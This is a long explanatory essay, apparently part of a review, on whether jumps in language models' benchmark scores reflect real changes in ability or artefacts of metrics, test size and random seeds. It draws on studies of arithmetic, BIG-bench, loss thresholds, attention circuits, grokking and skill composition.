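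Fitting GPT-3's three-digit addition scores requires an exponent of only 0.08 from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, where the score stayed below 1%, but 0.97 from 6.7 billion to 13 billion and 0.93 from 13 billion to 175 billion. The last two exponents are close enough that one smooth curve fits the three largest models, but a single power law can't also fit the smaller ones. Two-digit addition has the same problem, with an exponent of 0.15 up to 6.7 billion parameters and 1.9 from there to 13 billion.

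This bend doesn't prove a sudden change inside the models. Each low score rests on at most 18 right answers, so a few lucky guesses or easy sums could keep it above the formula's prediction. The power law also has to fail for very small models, because its predicted loss grows without limit as models shrink, while guessing digits evenly gives a loss of only 2.3 per digit. Even so, the simplest version of the theory doesn't fit the best-known jump over its whole range. Schaeffer and colleagues used the power law only as an illustration, but without it their argument needs separate evidence that the loss on these answers fell smoothly.

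The calculation also supports a limited form of the claim that capabilities rise faster than linearly. While accuracy is still low, a smooth improvement in token predictions can make exact-match accuracy grow faster than model size if the exponent is steep. This stage has to end well before the model becomes reliable.

### The arithmetic test

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on models from the GPT-3 family, including versions OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. They scored the same outputs by exact match and by token edit distance, the fewest tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the right answer.

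Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped only at larger model sizes, but under edit distance they improved gradually with size. Each extra digit lowered accuracy by a similar factor and raised edit distance by a similar amount, roughly as the theory predicted.

The outputs were identical, so only the scoring could explain the difference between the curves. The experiment's weakness is the small number of models. OpenAI offered four sizes for public use at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, but not the 13-billion-parameter model, where performance on addition had first jumped in 2020. The experiment could not have detected a sharp bend in edit distance within the 26-fold gap between the two largest models.

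Two-digit multiplication was also an easy case for the critique, because performance on it had never grown faster than proportionally with scale in the original results. Three-digit addition would have been a harder test.

In the paper, a "linear" metric is one that changes in proportion to the error rate per token, which is easy to confuse with performance that grows linearly with model size. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, described the results as "continuous, linear growth in model abilities as model size grows". The formula doesn't imply linear growth with model size. In the invented example, the number of correct tokens in a five-token answer rises from 1.8 to 3.6 as the model grows from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters, an elasticity of 0.3. Replacing exact match with edit distance removes the jump,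 but the returns still diminish strongly.

### Tests that are too small to register progress

A small test can hide progress even if the metric stays the same. On a test of n questions, the smallest score above zero is 1/n, which Schaeffer and colleagues call the test's resolution. The 1-billion-parameter model in the example gets 0.7% of five-token answers right. On a test of 100 questions, it would have about an even chance of scoring zero, in which case it would appear unable to do the task. One of the BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA appeared to jump, Logical Arguments, had only 32 questions.

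The Stanford team generated more arithmetic problems and found that even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance. On a logarithmic vertical axis, accuracy rose without an obvious break. This is good evidence against reading "absent in smaller models" strictly, at least for arithmetic. It adds less to the 2020 results, which had already shown small models scoring slightly above zero.

Berti and colleagues object that the logarithmic axis makes the curves look smoother than they are. On the longer problems, accuracy rises from below 10% to nearly 100% between the smaller models and the largest, which they consider a jump by any reasonable standard. They also point out that the paper describes its formula as "qualitatively" matching the data, without giving error bounds or a statistical test. Both criticisms are fair. A logarithmic axis is right for showing that a score of one in a thousand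 isn't zero, but it doesn't make a rise of 90 percentage points unimportant.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, increased the resolution much further by having a model answer the same question repeatedly instead of adding questions. The model continued until it succeeded once or twice, or reached a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If it took 50,000 attempts to get one right answer, they estimated its chance of success at 1 in 50,000. They tested models they had trained themselves, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters.

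Their work tests the Stanford formula more precisely, because they derived the same equation from the scaling law for loss. If the equation holds, a graph of ln(−ln(accuracy)) against ln(N) is a straight line with slope −a. The line was close to straight for writing short programs, working out dates and naming films from emoji. The largest model solved the film task, a standard example of a breakthrough, only 0.26% of the time, so an ordinary test could easily have shown only zeros.

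Eight other BIG-bench tasks, which test whether a model can pick up an unnatural pattern from examples in the prompt, gave a different result. On five of them, accuracy accelerated more than the formula allows, and the other three had too few usable measurements among the smallest models to judge. GPT-3's addition scores curve in the same direction as those five. The evidence is thin, since Hu and colleagues used only 20 questions per task and small models, but better resolution did not make every curve follow the formula.

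They also proved that having several steps can't explain this acceleration if each step follows the formula with its own exponent. As models grow, the steps that improve quickly stop causing failures and the slowest-improving steps come to determine the result, so progress falls behind the straight line. Requiring many correct steps can still make a curve start late and look steep. Hu and colleagues suggested that the acceleration might instead come from larger models switching to a better method of solving the task, although they described their check of this idea as superficial.

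### Which metrics show jumps on BIG-bench

Most large models were private in 2023, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that a real jump in ability should appear under any sensible metric, while a jump created by scoring should appear only under certain ones. They looked for jumps with BIG-bench's breakthroughness formula.

At most 5 of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench's task designers preferred showed possible emergence for any combination of task and model family. Only 4 metrics appeared in the list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had identified by hand, and 2 of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and no credit otherwise.

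The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Exact match and multiple-choice grading are very common ways to score a language model, so many of the jumps would appear under them even if scoring had nothing to do with the jumps. It would be more useful to compare these two metrics' share of the jumps with their share of all results, but the paper doesn't do this.

Berti and colleagues also criticise the cut-off for a jump. They say a result counted as emergent only if it scored above 100 on the formula, and they think scores from 20 to 100 could also qualify. They give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the formula gives 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. In GPT-3's original results, three-digit addition passes the cut-off easily at 321, but two-digit multiplication gets only 20,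 even though the Stanford team had chosen it for re-scoring as a prominent case of emergence.

The paper also warns that a search through so many results will find some jumps by chance. It estimates around a million combinations, based on at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. Those figures multiply to only about 88,000, but that is still enough for chance to produce some striking graphs. Chance can't easily explain an ability that appears in several model families, though, as arithmetic did in GPT-3 and LaMDA.

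The team then switched to the Brier score on tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grading. For a question with two outcomes, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right one. If that probability rises from 0.45 to 0.51, the multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score improves only from 0.30 to 0.24. LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this test, because a fourth hadn't jumped under the original metric. On the larger exam-style benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that the turning point remained when they used Brier scores.

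### Jumps made on purpose in vision models

If a metric can create a jump, it should be possible to produce one where none has been reported. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no sudden abilities in image models, so they tried to create some by changing the scoring.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports experiments with small networks trained to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the score instead counted only images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, for some cut-offs it stayed near zero and then rose sharply. The paper reports a similar result for networks that recognise handwriting. Accuracy on single characters or digits rose smoothly, but when a network had to classify a whole group correctly to get any credit, the curve looked like a published emergent ability. The effect was especially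 strong when only a few network sizes were plotted.

Miranda saw this as the reverse of the GPT-3 test. In his AIhub interview, he compared it to an experiment in which the researcher changes one variable and observes the effect. The result shows that a metric can be enough to create a jump, but not that metrics caused the jumps in language models, some of which could still reflect sudden changes in ability.

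The handwriting results also count against part of the theory. Each image gets an all-or-nothing score, as with multiple-choice grade, yet average accuracy rose smoothly. A benchmark averages over many questions. Each question may flip from wrong to right at a particular model size, but if the flips happen at different sizes, the average rises gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic case of a jump, in which a hidden score rises steadily until it crosses a pass mark. For a whole benchmark to jump this way, many questions have to cross the pass mark at about the same size, and an all-or-nothing metric doesn't explain why they would.

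### Whether partial credit measures the ability

In a 2023 reply to the critique, Wei accepted that some abilities look gradual under other metrics but thought exact match was often the right one. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei saw little use in giving it partial credit and thought any rule for doing so would be arbitrary.

Berti and colleagues make the same objection with an example. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If a model answers 2724, only one token is wrong, so the edit distance is 1, although the answer is off by 7,000. An answer of 9723 has the same edit distance but is off by only 1.

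This is a good reason not to treat edit distance as a measure of arithmetic skill. A model could improve its score by learning how many digits an answer should have, or by guessing the first digit from the size of the numbers, without learning to carry. However, the Stanford team only needed a score that changes in step with the error rate per token, to check whether the models' outputs were improving before exact match could show it. Berti and colleagues' example is consistent with the finding that the digits improve gradually, but it undermines the further inference that the ability to add does too.

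Miranda defended partial credit by comparing models with schoolchildren. A pupil who forgets to carry a 1 usually gets some marks, and a teacher wouldn't conclude that the pupil can't do mathematics. The comparison works best when the examiner can see the working. Without it, a wrong digit might come from a small slip in a sound method or from no method at all, and edit distance gives both the same score.

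### The evidence that already existed

The idea that metrics hide gradual progress wasn't new. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already seen LaMDA's loss improve while its scores stayed flat. Schaeffer and colleagues credit the BIG-bench team with raising the possibility, and say they contributed by turning it into precise predictions and testing them.

The earlier results only partly support the critique. On three tasks with written answers, Wei and colleagues found that loss improved throughout but had an "elbow", where it began to improve faster, at the same model size where the ordinary score jumped. Wei later singled out transcription from the phonetic alphabet, where the elbow was large. In a case like this, a continuous metric makes the change less dramatic but doesn't remove it.

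On three multiple-choice tasks, larger models gave higher average log-probabilities to the right answers, but also to the wrong ones. Wei and colleagues attributed this to larger models making fewer extreme predictions. Accuracy rose substantially only when the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers diverged. Xia and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the 30-billion and 175-billion-parameter OPT models, where the gap between right and wrong options began to widen at about the point in training when accuracy began to rise sharply. A falling loss on the right answer therefore doesn't always mean that a model is getting better at choosing it, because the model may only be getting better at predicting the kind of words that appear in all the options.

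Wei and colleagues had also objected that scores jump on multiple-choice tasks, which have no long answer in which small errors can add up. This is a strong objection to explaining every jump by answer length, but a weaker one to the critique as a whole, because multiple-choice grading is also all-or-nothing.

Wei and colleagues still saw the jumps under partial-credit metrics including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare a model's output with reference texts. The Stanford team's appendix shows that both can exaggerate small changes. BLEU counts matching runs of one, two, three and four words and combines the results by multiplication. Under the standard rule, a text without a matching four-word run therefore scores zero, even if it is a perfect three-word answer. This makes a jump in BLEU poor evidence of a jump in ability. Wei and colleagues also saw the jumps under BLEURT, which the appendix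 doesn't discuss.

### Sharpness, unpredictability and practical importance

The critique most weakens the claim that abilities appear sharply. After 2023, a flat line followed by a jump in exact match was no longer enough to show that a model had changed suddenly, particularly if the answers were long, the test was small or the model sizes were far apart. The paper concludes only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and that nothing in it rules out real ones. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, says that jumps also occur with one-step predictions and continuous metrics. The elbows in LaMDA's loss are examples, so the claim of sharpness still holds for some tasks.

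The dispute barely weakens the claim that capabilities are unpredictable, although Schaeffer's public comments suggested otherwise. He told Stanford HAI that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". But the Stanford team re-scored existing models and didn't forecast the score of any new one. A curve that looks smooth with all its points plotted may still be hard to extend from the lower points alone. In the invented example, someone who knew that the loss was 1 at 1 billion parameters, but could only place the exponent between 0.4 and 0.6, would expect a 100-billion-parameter model to get anywhere from 45% to 73% of five-token answers right.

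Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will jump, or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable. Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict exact-match scores, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Schaeffer and other researchers studied the problem of prediction separately in 2024.

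The jumps matter in practice even if the critique is right. If people need whole answers to be right, a model that goes from 1% to 80% correct has become useful to them, however gradually its accuracy on individual digits improved. The reading-group slides raise a similar objection, that many of the capabilities people care about may not depend smoothly on the probability of each token. How much a jump matters also depends on what happens to the wrong answers. A program that is right 21% of the time could be valuable if a computer can check its output and rerun it, while a payroll department might have no use for one that is right 85% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and say they know of no study that measures whether human judgements of quality have thresholds.

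## Experiments that test whether a jump is a real change in the model

Re-scoring old answers can show that a metric exaggerated a jump, but not what happened inside the model. To investigate that, researchers have followed models through training, removed the solved examples from the prompt, trained the same model many times, and examined which parts of the network change when an ability appears. Most of this work used models far smaller than GPT-3, and much of it varied training time or the random seed while keeping model size fixed.

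### A threshold in loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du and colleagues, tests whether a model's abilities depend on how well it predicts text, measured by its loss, regardless of its size. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. Models of different sizes that had reached the same loss got about the same scores. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens, showed the same pattern.

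On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually rather than in a sudden jump. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

Du and colleagues still found the bend when they scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability given to the right option. They also used the Brier score, which they calculated by adding up the squared errors over all four options, so lower is better. A model that knows nothing about the questions scores 1.5 on average if it always puts its full confidence in option A, and 0.75 if it gives each option 25%. Their own models' Brier scores improved early in training without beating 0.75, which means only that the models had learned to spread their guesses evenly.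 The scores began to improve beyond 0.75 at the loss threshold.

Du and colleagues made the same objection to the Stanford finding that LaMDA's jumps disappear under the Brier score. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks, so the smaller models' smooth improvement was not improvement at the tasks. The calculation assumes that the Stanford team averaged its scores in a particular way, which Du and colleagues inferred from one result that otherwise looked too low.

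The evidence that loss predicts scores is broader than the evidence for a threshold. GSM8K was scored only by exact match, so all-or-nothing scoring could explain why improvement appeared late. The 28 smaller models never rose clearly above chance on the four benchmarks. Published LLaMA results mostly fitted the link between loss and scores, but they covered question answering and common sense, not the exams or word problems. The threshold of 2.2 also depends on the training text and how it is divided into tokens, so its closeness to the 2.1 that Xia and colleagues found for OPT means little. Loss can also fail to predict scores. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well but performed very differently on material unlike their training data.

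Du and colleagues turned the threshold into a statement about size. With the training text held fixed, loss follows

L = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in parameters can remove. A threshold loss η therefore corresponds to a threshold size, below which the score above chance is zero. They don't specify how the score rises after that. If it rises in a straight line as the loss falls, a little calculus gives

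elasticity = α × (L − L∞) / (η − L).

Just past the threshold, η − L is close to zero and the elasticity is very large. The elasticity falls to 1 when the model is (1 + α)^(1/α) times the threshold size, or about 2.4 times if α is 0.35, as in DeepMind's law. At ten times the threshold size, it is 0.28. With a loss threshold, the score above chance would therefore grow faster than model size only for slightly more than one doubling of model size past the threshold.

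### Whether examples in the prompt explain the jumps

Many of the reported jumps come from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes solved examples. If larger models are simply better at using those examples, the jumps on dozens of tests might all reflect one ability. Lu and colleagues tested this in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, a 2023 study described by Berti and colleagues. They gave 22 tasks to models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families. They separated the effect of the examples from that of instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions.

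Without solved examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on 20 of the tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which tests memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests the forms of language. Lu and colleagues concluded that the other abilities require learning from the prompt, and that instruction tuning improves performance without producing genuine reasoning.

If this explanation is right, the long list of emergent abilities is much weaker evidence than it looks, because a single change could have produced most of it. But GPT-3's arithmetic doesn't fit the explanation well, because its two-digit addition score jumped even without examples in the prompt. Examples also show the model what format an answer should take, as well as teaching the task. A model that fails without them may have the ability but answer in the wrong format, such as writing a sentence when the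 test requires a single letter.

In the loss experiments, all four benchmarks on which scores began improving late used solved examples, as Lu and colleagues would expect. But so did four of the eight on which scores improved from the beginning, including the trivia and reading-comprehension tests, so relying on examples is not enough to produce a threshold. Du and colleagues suspected that the four benchmarks started late because they were harder, since they were school and professional exams and multi-step problems.

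Berti and colleagues doubt that the findings still apply, and point to later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 96.4% on GSM8K. That score shows progress but doesn't test the explanation, because developers gave the later models much more training of other kinds. Even if the explanation is right, it leaves open whether the ability to learn from a prompt arrives gradually or suddenly.

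### The same model trained many times

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training text. Changing the seed gives a different model of the same size. The curves that started the debate included only one model at each size, so a jump could be partly due to a lucky seed.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much chance affects model performance. In one experiment they trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with hints marking each digit's position, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, most models either could handle the longer sums or could not, with few in between. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. But the share of models that succeeded, meaning they scored above 20% accuracy, mostly rose gradually, as did the average score of the successful models.

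On a similar counting task, two series of models had the same settings and different seeds, but one showed a clear jump and the other an almost straight line.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of learning a skill at one size and a 60% chance at twice that size. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 36% chance of seeing only the larger one succeed, and could then reasonably report an emergent ability. There is a 16% chance that only the smaller one succeeds, which would look like inverse scaling. Neither result is good evidence about the effect of size, which raised the chance of success by a factor of only 1.5.

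The models still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so exact-match scoring did not create the split. In this respect their result supports the view that the jumps are real, because each model has either learned the method or hasn't. It also counts against the idea that a particular size unlocks an ability. There was a minimum, since one-layer models never managed the longer sums however wide they were, and successful models first appeared at three layers. But most models at that minimum still failed, and the typical score jumped only at a larger size.

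Training a model like GPT-3 hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the team used two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most runs of the smaller model scored close to 0%. At a 10% share, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above a 20% share, all of them scored about 25% or better. The larger model reliably reached that level at a 10% share.

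A score of zero on a four-option test means that the model isn't producing valid answers. Most of the jump here came from learning to reply with one of the options, which is a real change in behaviour but a less impressive one than acquiring knowledge of law or medicine. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger model went through its training mixture five times and the smaller one only twice.

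A third experiment, on English grammar, made the meaning of the split clearer. The models turned statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted two rules, a correct one based on sentence structure and an incorrect one based only on word order. The models were then tested on sentences for which the two rules give different answers. Most of the six-layer models scored 100% because they had learned the correct rule, while some scored 0% because they had learned the word-order rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. They scored higher than the six-layer models that had learned the wrong rule, although the six-layer models were more systematic.

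If failed models score zero, the average score is the chance of success multiplied by the average score of successful models, so its elasticity with respect to model size is the sum of theirs. A chance of success that rises from 10% to 90% while size doubles contributes 3.2 to that sum, compared with 1 for proportional growth, but it can't rise much further after that. Zhao and colleagues don't report these elasticities, and their fully trained models were tiny, so it is unknown how much of the variation remains in models with billions of parameters. Even where several model families show the same jump, as with arithmetic, luck could have shifted the size at which each jump occurred.

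Large collections of models also suggest gradual change. Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, analysed one set of 1,186 models and another of 4,569 on twelve benchmarks in total. None of the benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and about 84 billion on the harder ones. Since these models came from many developers with different data and methods, averaging them could obscure a threshold within each family.

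### Circuits that form suddenly

Almost all of these models are transformers, a network design whose layers contain attention heads. For each token, an attention head assigns weights that sum to 1 to that token and the ones before it, then collects information from them in proportion to those weights. A circuit is a group of heads or other parts that performs an identifiable task.

The best-known circuit uses induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a text contains "attention", split into the tokens "atten" and "tion", and "atten" later appears again. One head records at each token which token came before it, so the earlier "tion" is marked as following "atten". At the new "atten", a second head finds the token with that mark and copies it, so the model predicts "tion". Each head is of little use for this task without the other, which may be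 why the ability appears late and all at once.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether such circuits cause the jumps. They used Pythia models at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and up to 154 saved copies of each model. When the task was to repeat a string of numbers, some of the smallest models never succeeded, while all ten succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. Within a single model, the probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. For most of training, those copies are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the run.

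This jump is in a continuous metric on a one-token answer, so neither all-or-nothing scoring nor answer length can explain it. To find the cause, the team inserted the attention weights that a head assigned after the jump into the copy of the model saved just before the jump, leaving everything else unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right token. Changing the top 16 together recovered most of the improvement. The same approach worked for completing a numbered list and for working out who received something in a sentence with two names.

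This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed part of a model and the ability appeared. However, they chose the heads using the same prompt on which they measured the effect. They also analysed single prompts, because performance on different prompts for the same task jumped at different times. A benchmark with hundreds of questions would therefore rise more smoothly than performance on any one question. In the copying task, the top heads for different prompts overlapped about five times as much as expected by chance, which suggests a partly shared mechanism.

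An artificial task shows how sudden drops in loss on individual digits combine into the total loss. The model reads 16 random zeros and ones and predicts 16 more, each of which depends on three particular digits of the input. It can predict an output digit only after its attention heads have found the right three, and its loss on that digit then falls from the level of guessing to nearly zero. The total loss therefore falls in steps, one for each digit learned. The steps are visible with 16 patterns, but with many thousands of patterns of varying difficulty, each step would be too small to notice and the total loss would look smooth.

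The difficult part was learning which digits to attend to. When each output depended on 8 of the 16 digits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. After the researchers guided its attention heads toward the relevant digits, it learned the task in fewer than 1,000 steps.

Baherwani and colleagues found results which imply that, for a fixed amount of training, the share of models with a simple skill can rise quickly with size until all of them have it. They don't estimate an elasticity. The artificial task shows that parameter count isn't what matters most. Extra heads helped, probably because each one is another chance to find the pattern, but extra layers hurt. A model with one layer solved the task, while models with 8 or 12 layers failed despite having many more parameters. The researchers studied only elementary abilities in real language models, and they don't claim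 that the finding extends to harder abilities or to models above a billion parameters.

### Delayed generalisation and small transformers

A related kind of jump, called grokking, occurs long after a network seems to have finished learning. Power and colleagues observed it in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. They trained the networks on some of the possible sums and tested them on the rest. The networks first memorised the training sums, making almost no errors on them but doing no better than chance on new ones. Much later, they suddenly began to get the new sums right.

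Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory analyses modular arithmetic using Fourier coordinates, which in effect place the numbers around a circle and turn addition into rotation. A network that represents numbers this way can solve sums it has never seen. The change does not show in the training loss because the loss was already close to zero.

Most large language models see most of their text only once or a few times, so they rarely memorise all of it. Du and colleagues nevertheless suggest a connection to grokking, because a model might have fully fitted one pattern in its training text, such as addition, while still having much to learn about the rest. This remains a conjecture. Grokking is also not direct evidence about returns to size, since the network stays the same size throughout. It would produce a jump in a graph against size only if larger models made the change sooner, so that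 some had made it by the end of training and others had not.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for phase transitions, which are sudden changes like water turning to steam, in ordinary text. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds, and examined its output over 600 steps. The loss fell smoothly, but several other measures shifted together between about steps 230 and 250. The average length of the real words the model produced rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply.

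Hong and Hong mainly measured how evenly real words were spread through the output. They split the text into blocks of 21 words, counted the real words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. Completely random events would give a ratio of 1, and a lower ratio indicates regularity. The ratio for real words fell from near 1 to well below it, while the ratio for invented words rose. Hong and Hong interpret these changes as a reorganisation of the model.

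Most of that reversal follows from simple arithmetic. If each word is independently real with probability p, the ratio is 1 − p for real words and p for invented ones. As p rises from near 0 towards 1, the ratio for real words falls from about 1 and the ratio for invented words rises towards 1, even though nothing about the spacing has changed. The measure therefore mainly reflects the model getting more words right. Hong and Hong treat the agreement between their measures as confirmation, but several of them would move together simply because more words were right.

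The growth in word length doesn't have this problem, and it shows that a model's writing can change fairly quickly while its loss changes smoothly. But the study used one model and one small text and varied only training time, so it provides no evidence that capability rises faster than linearly with model size.

### Knowledge in discrete units

Michaud and colleagues' quantization model is the most complete attempt to reconcile abilities that appear suddenly with a loss that falls smoothly. It assumes that a network's knowledge comes in separate units, each of which the network either has or lacks, and that the network learns the most frequently useful units first. Baherwani and colleagues consider their results support for the quantization model, because one of the units that Michaud and colleagues had identified in Pythia, the ability to continue a numbered list, appeared abruptly.

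The total loss falls smoothly if the usefulness of the units follows a power law. Suppose the unit in position k is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1 + α), and each unit takes the same number of parameters. A model with N parameters then contains a number of units proportional to N, and the loss from the units it lacks falls as N^−α, as in the scaling law. The table shows an invented case with α = 0.35 and a million parameters per unit. Its last column is for a test with one question on each of the million most common units.

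| Parameters | Units known | Avoidable loss, compared with the smallest model | Score on a task that needs only unit 50,000 | Score on a test of the first million units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 45% | 0% | 1% |
| 100 billion | 100,000 | 20% | 100% | 10% |
| 1 trillion | 1,000,000 | 9% | 100% | 100% |

The same four models show strongly diminishing returns in loss, a sudden ability on one task, and exactly proportional growth on the broad test, so the choice of test determines which pattern a researcher finds. The theory assumes that the number of units grows in proportion to size. Loss falls more slowly because each new unit is rarer than the one before.

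Test scores can still rise faster than model size if the questions concentrate on a narrow band of units. Scores on a test that covered only units 10,000 to 100,000 would go from zero to perfect as models grew from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. Tasks chosen for their difficulty, like BIG-bench's, could easily cover such a band.

The theory's weak point is its evidence that knowledge comes in separate units. A few skills that appear abruptly don't establish that all knowledge comes in units. Copies of the same Pythia model trained with different random seeds also learned the same skill at very different times, so frequency can't fully determine the order in which skills are learned.

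Gu and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence that models may need to be larger to learn rare facts. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu's team mixed a small number of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical proportion of the mixture, a model learned almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Accuracy also changed sharply with model size, and both transitions remained when the team measured loss. Gu's team explains that a network with limited capacity uses it where it reduces the total loss most, so it stores rarely needed facts only after material that reduces the loss more. This gives a reason for thresholds in size, although real facts differ in frequency and would cross their thresholds at different sizes.

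### Combinations of skills

The best theoretical case for gains more than proportional to model size comes from tasks that combine skills. If a task needs k separate skills, and a model applies each one correctly with probability p, it succeeds with probability p^k. The elasticity of the whole task is k times that of one skill. If doubling a model's size raises p from 50% to 60%, an elasticity of 0.26, success on a task that needs five such skills rises from 3.1% to 7.8%, an elasticity of 1.3.

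This is the same arithmetic as for exact match, with skills in place of tokens. It also applies to multiple-choice questions, since a question can require five skills even though the answer is a single letter. The loss on each skill can fall smoothly while the score on tasks that combine them rises steeply.

The advantage disappears as the model becomes reliable. If doubling the size raises p from 90% to 92%, the elasticity for five skills is only 0.16. As with tokens, errors in different skills may occur together, and extra skills then make less difference than the formula predicts. According to Hu and colleagues' proof, combining smoothly improving skills also cannot explain the extra acceleration that they measured on some tasks.

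Combining skills has a larger effect if knowledge comes in discrete units. On the broad test in the table, a model ten times larger has learned ten times as many units. If each question instead needed two units chosen at random from the million, the score would rise a hundredfold between 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, from 0.01% to 1%. The elasticity would be 2, or 3 with three units per question.

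Whether this matters in practice depends on which skills people need to combine. In the same invented example, the 1-billion-parameter model has the required unit 93% of the time that ordinary text calls for one, and the 10-billion-parameter model has it 97% of the time. On questions that need two units, each drawn as often as it occurs in ordinary text, the tenfold increase in parameters raises the score from about 86% to 94%, an elasticity of only 0.04. Combining skills therefore gives more than proportional returns on problems made of rare parts, but almost no returns on problems made of common ones. The calculation also assumes that a model with both skills can combine them, which is a separate ability that could fail.

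### Whether a jump counts as emergence

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a jump in a score, even a real one, isn't emergence in the sense used in the study of complex systems. In that field, a property is emergent when a system has reorganised so that a simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. The flow of water is emergent in this sense, even if nothing about it is sudden, because engineers can predict it from the water's pressure and volume without tracking the molecules.

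A sudden jump in performance isn't enough to show emergence either. A computer program missing its last line may do nothing, then work perfectly once a programmer adds it, but it improves only because someone finished it. Krakauer and colleagues think training might do something similar to a language model, by adjusting billions of parameters individually until the model reproduces the patterns in human text. They call this a "knowledge-in" system, in contrast to a crystal or a gas, where complex behaviour comes from simple parts that nobody adjusted.

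They also reject the comparison with boiling water, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" on the horizontal axis stands for a huge and varied body of text and billions of interacting parameters.

Krakauer and colleagues would accept several kinds of evidence for emergence, all of which require looking inside the network. The network might reorganise as it grows, or pass through a critical point, in a way that allows a simpler description. It might form and use compressed representations, or develop a small set of building blocks from which it composes the rest. It might also use what it learned on one task to solve quite different ones. They say emergence typically involves at least some of these.

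A few studies come close to testing whether a jump is a real change in the model. One found that a language model's loss dropped suddenly when it acquired an internal representation of syntax. Another trained a transformer only on lists of legal Othello moves and found that it had built an internal map of the board. Krakauer and colleagues regard the Othello case as unproven, because a later study described the map as many separate rules of thumb and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose its moves.

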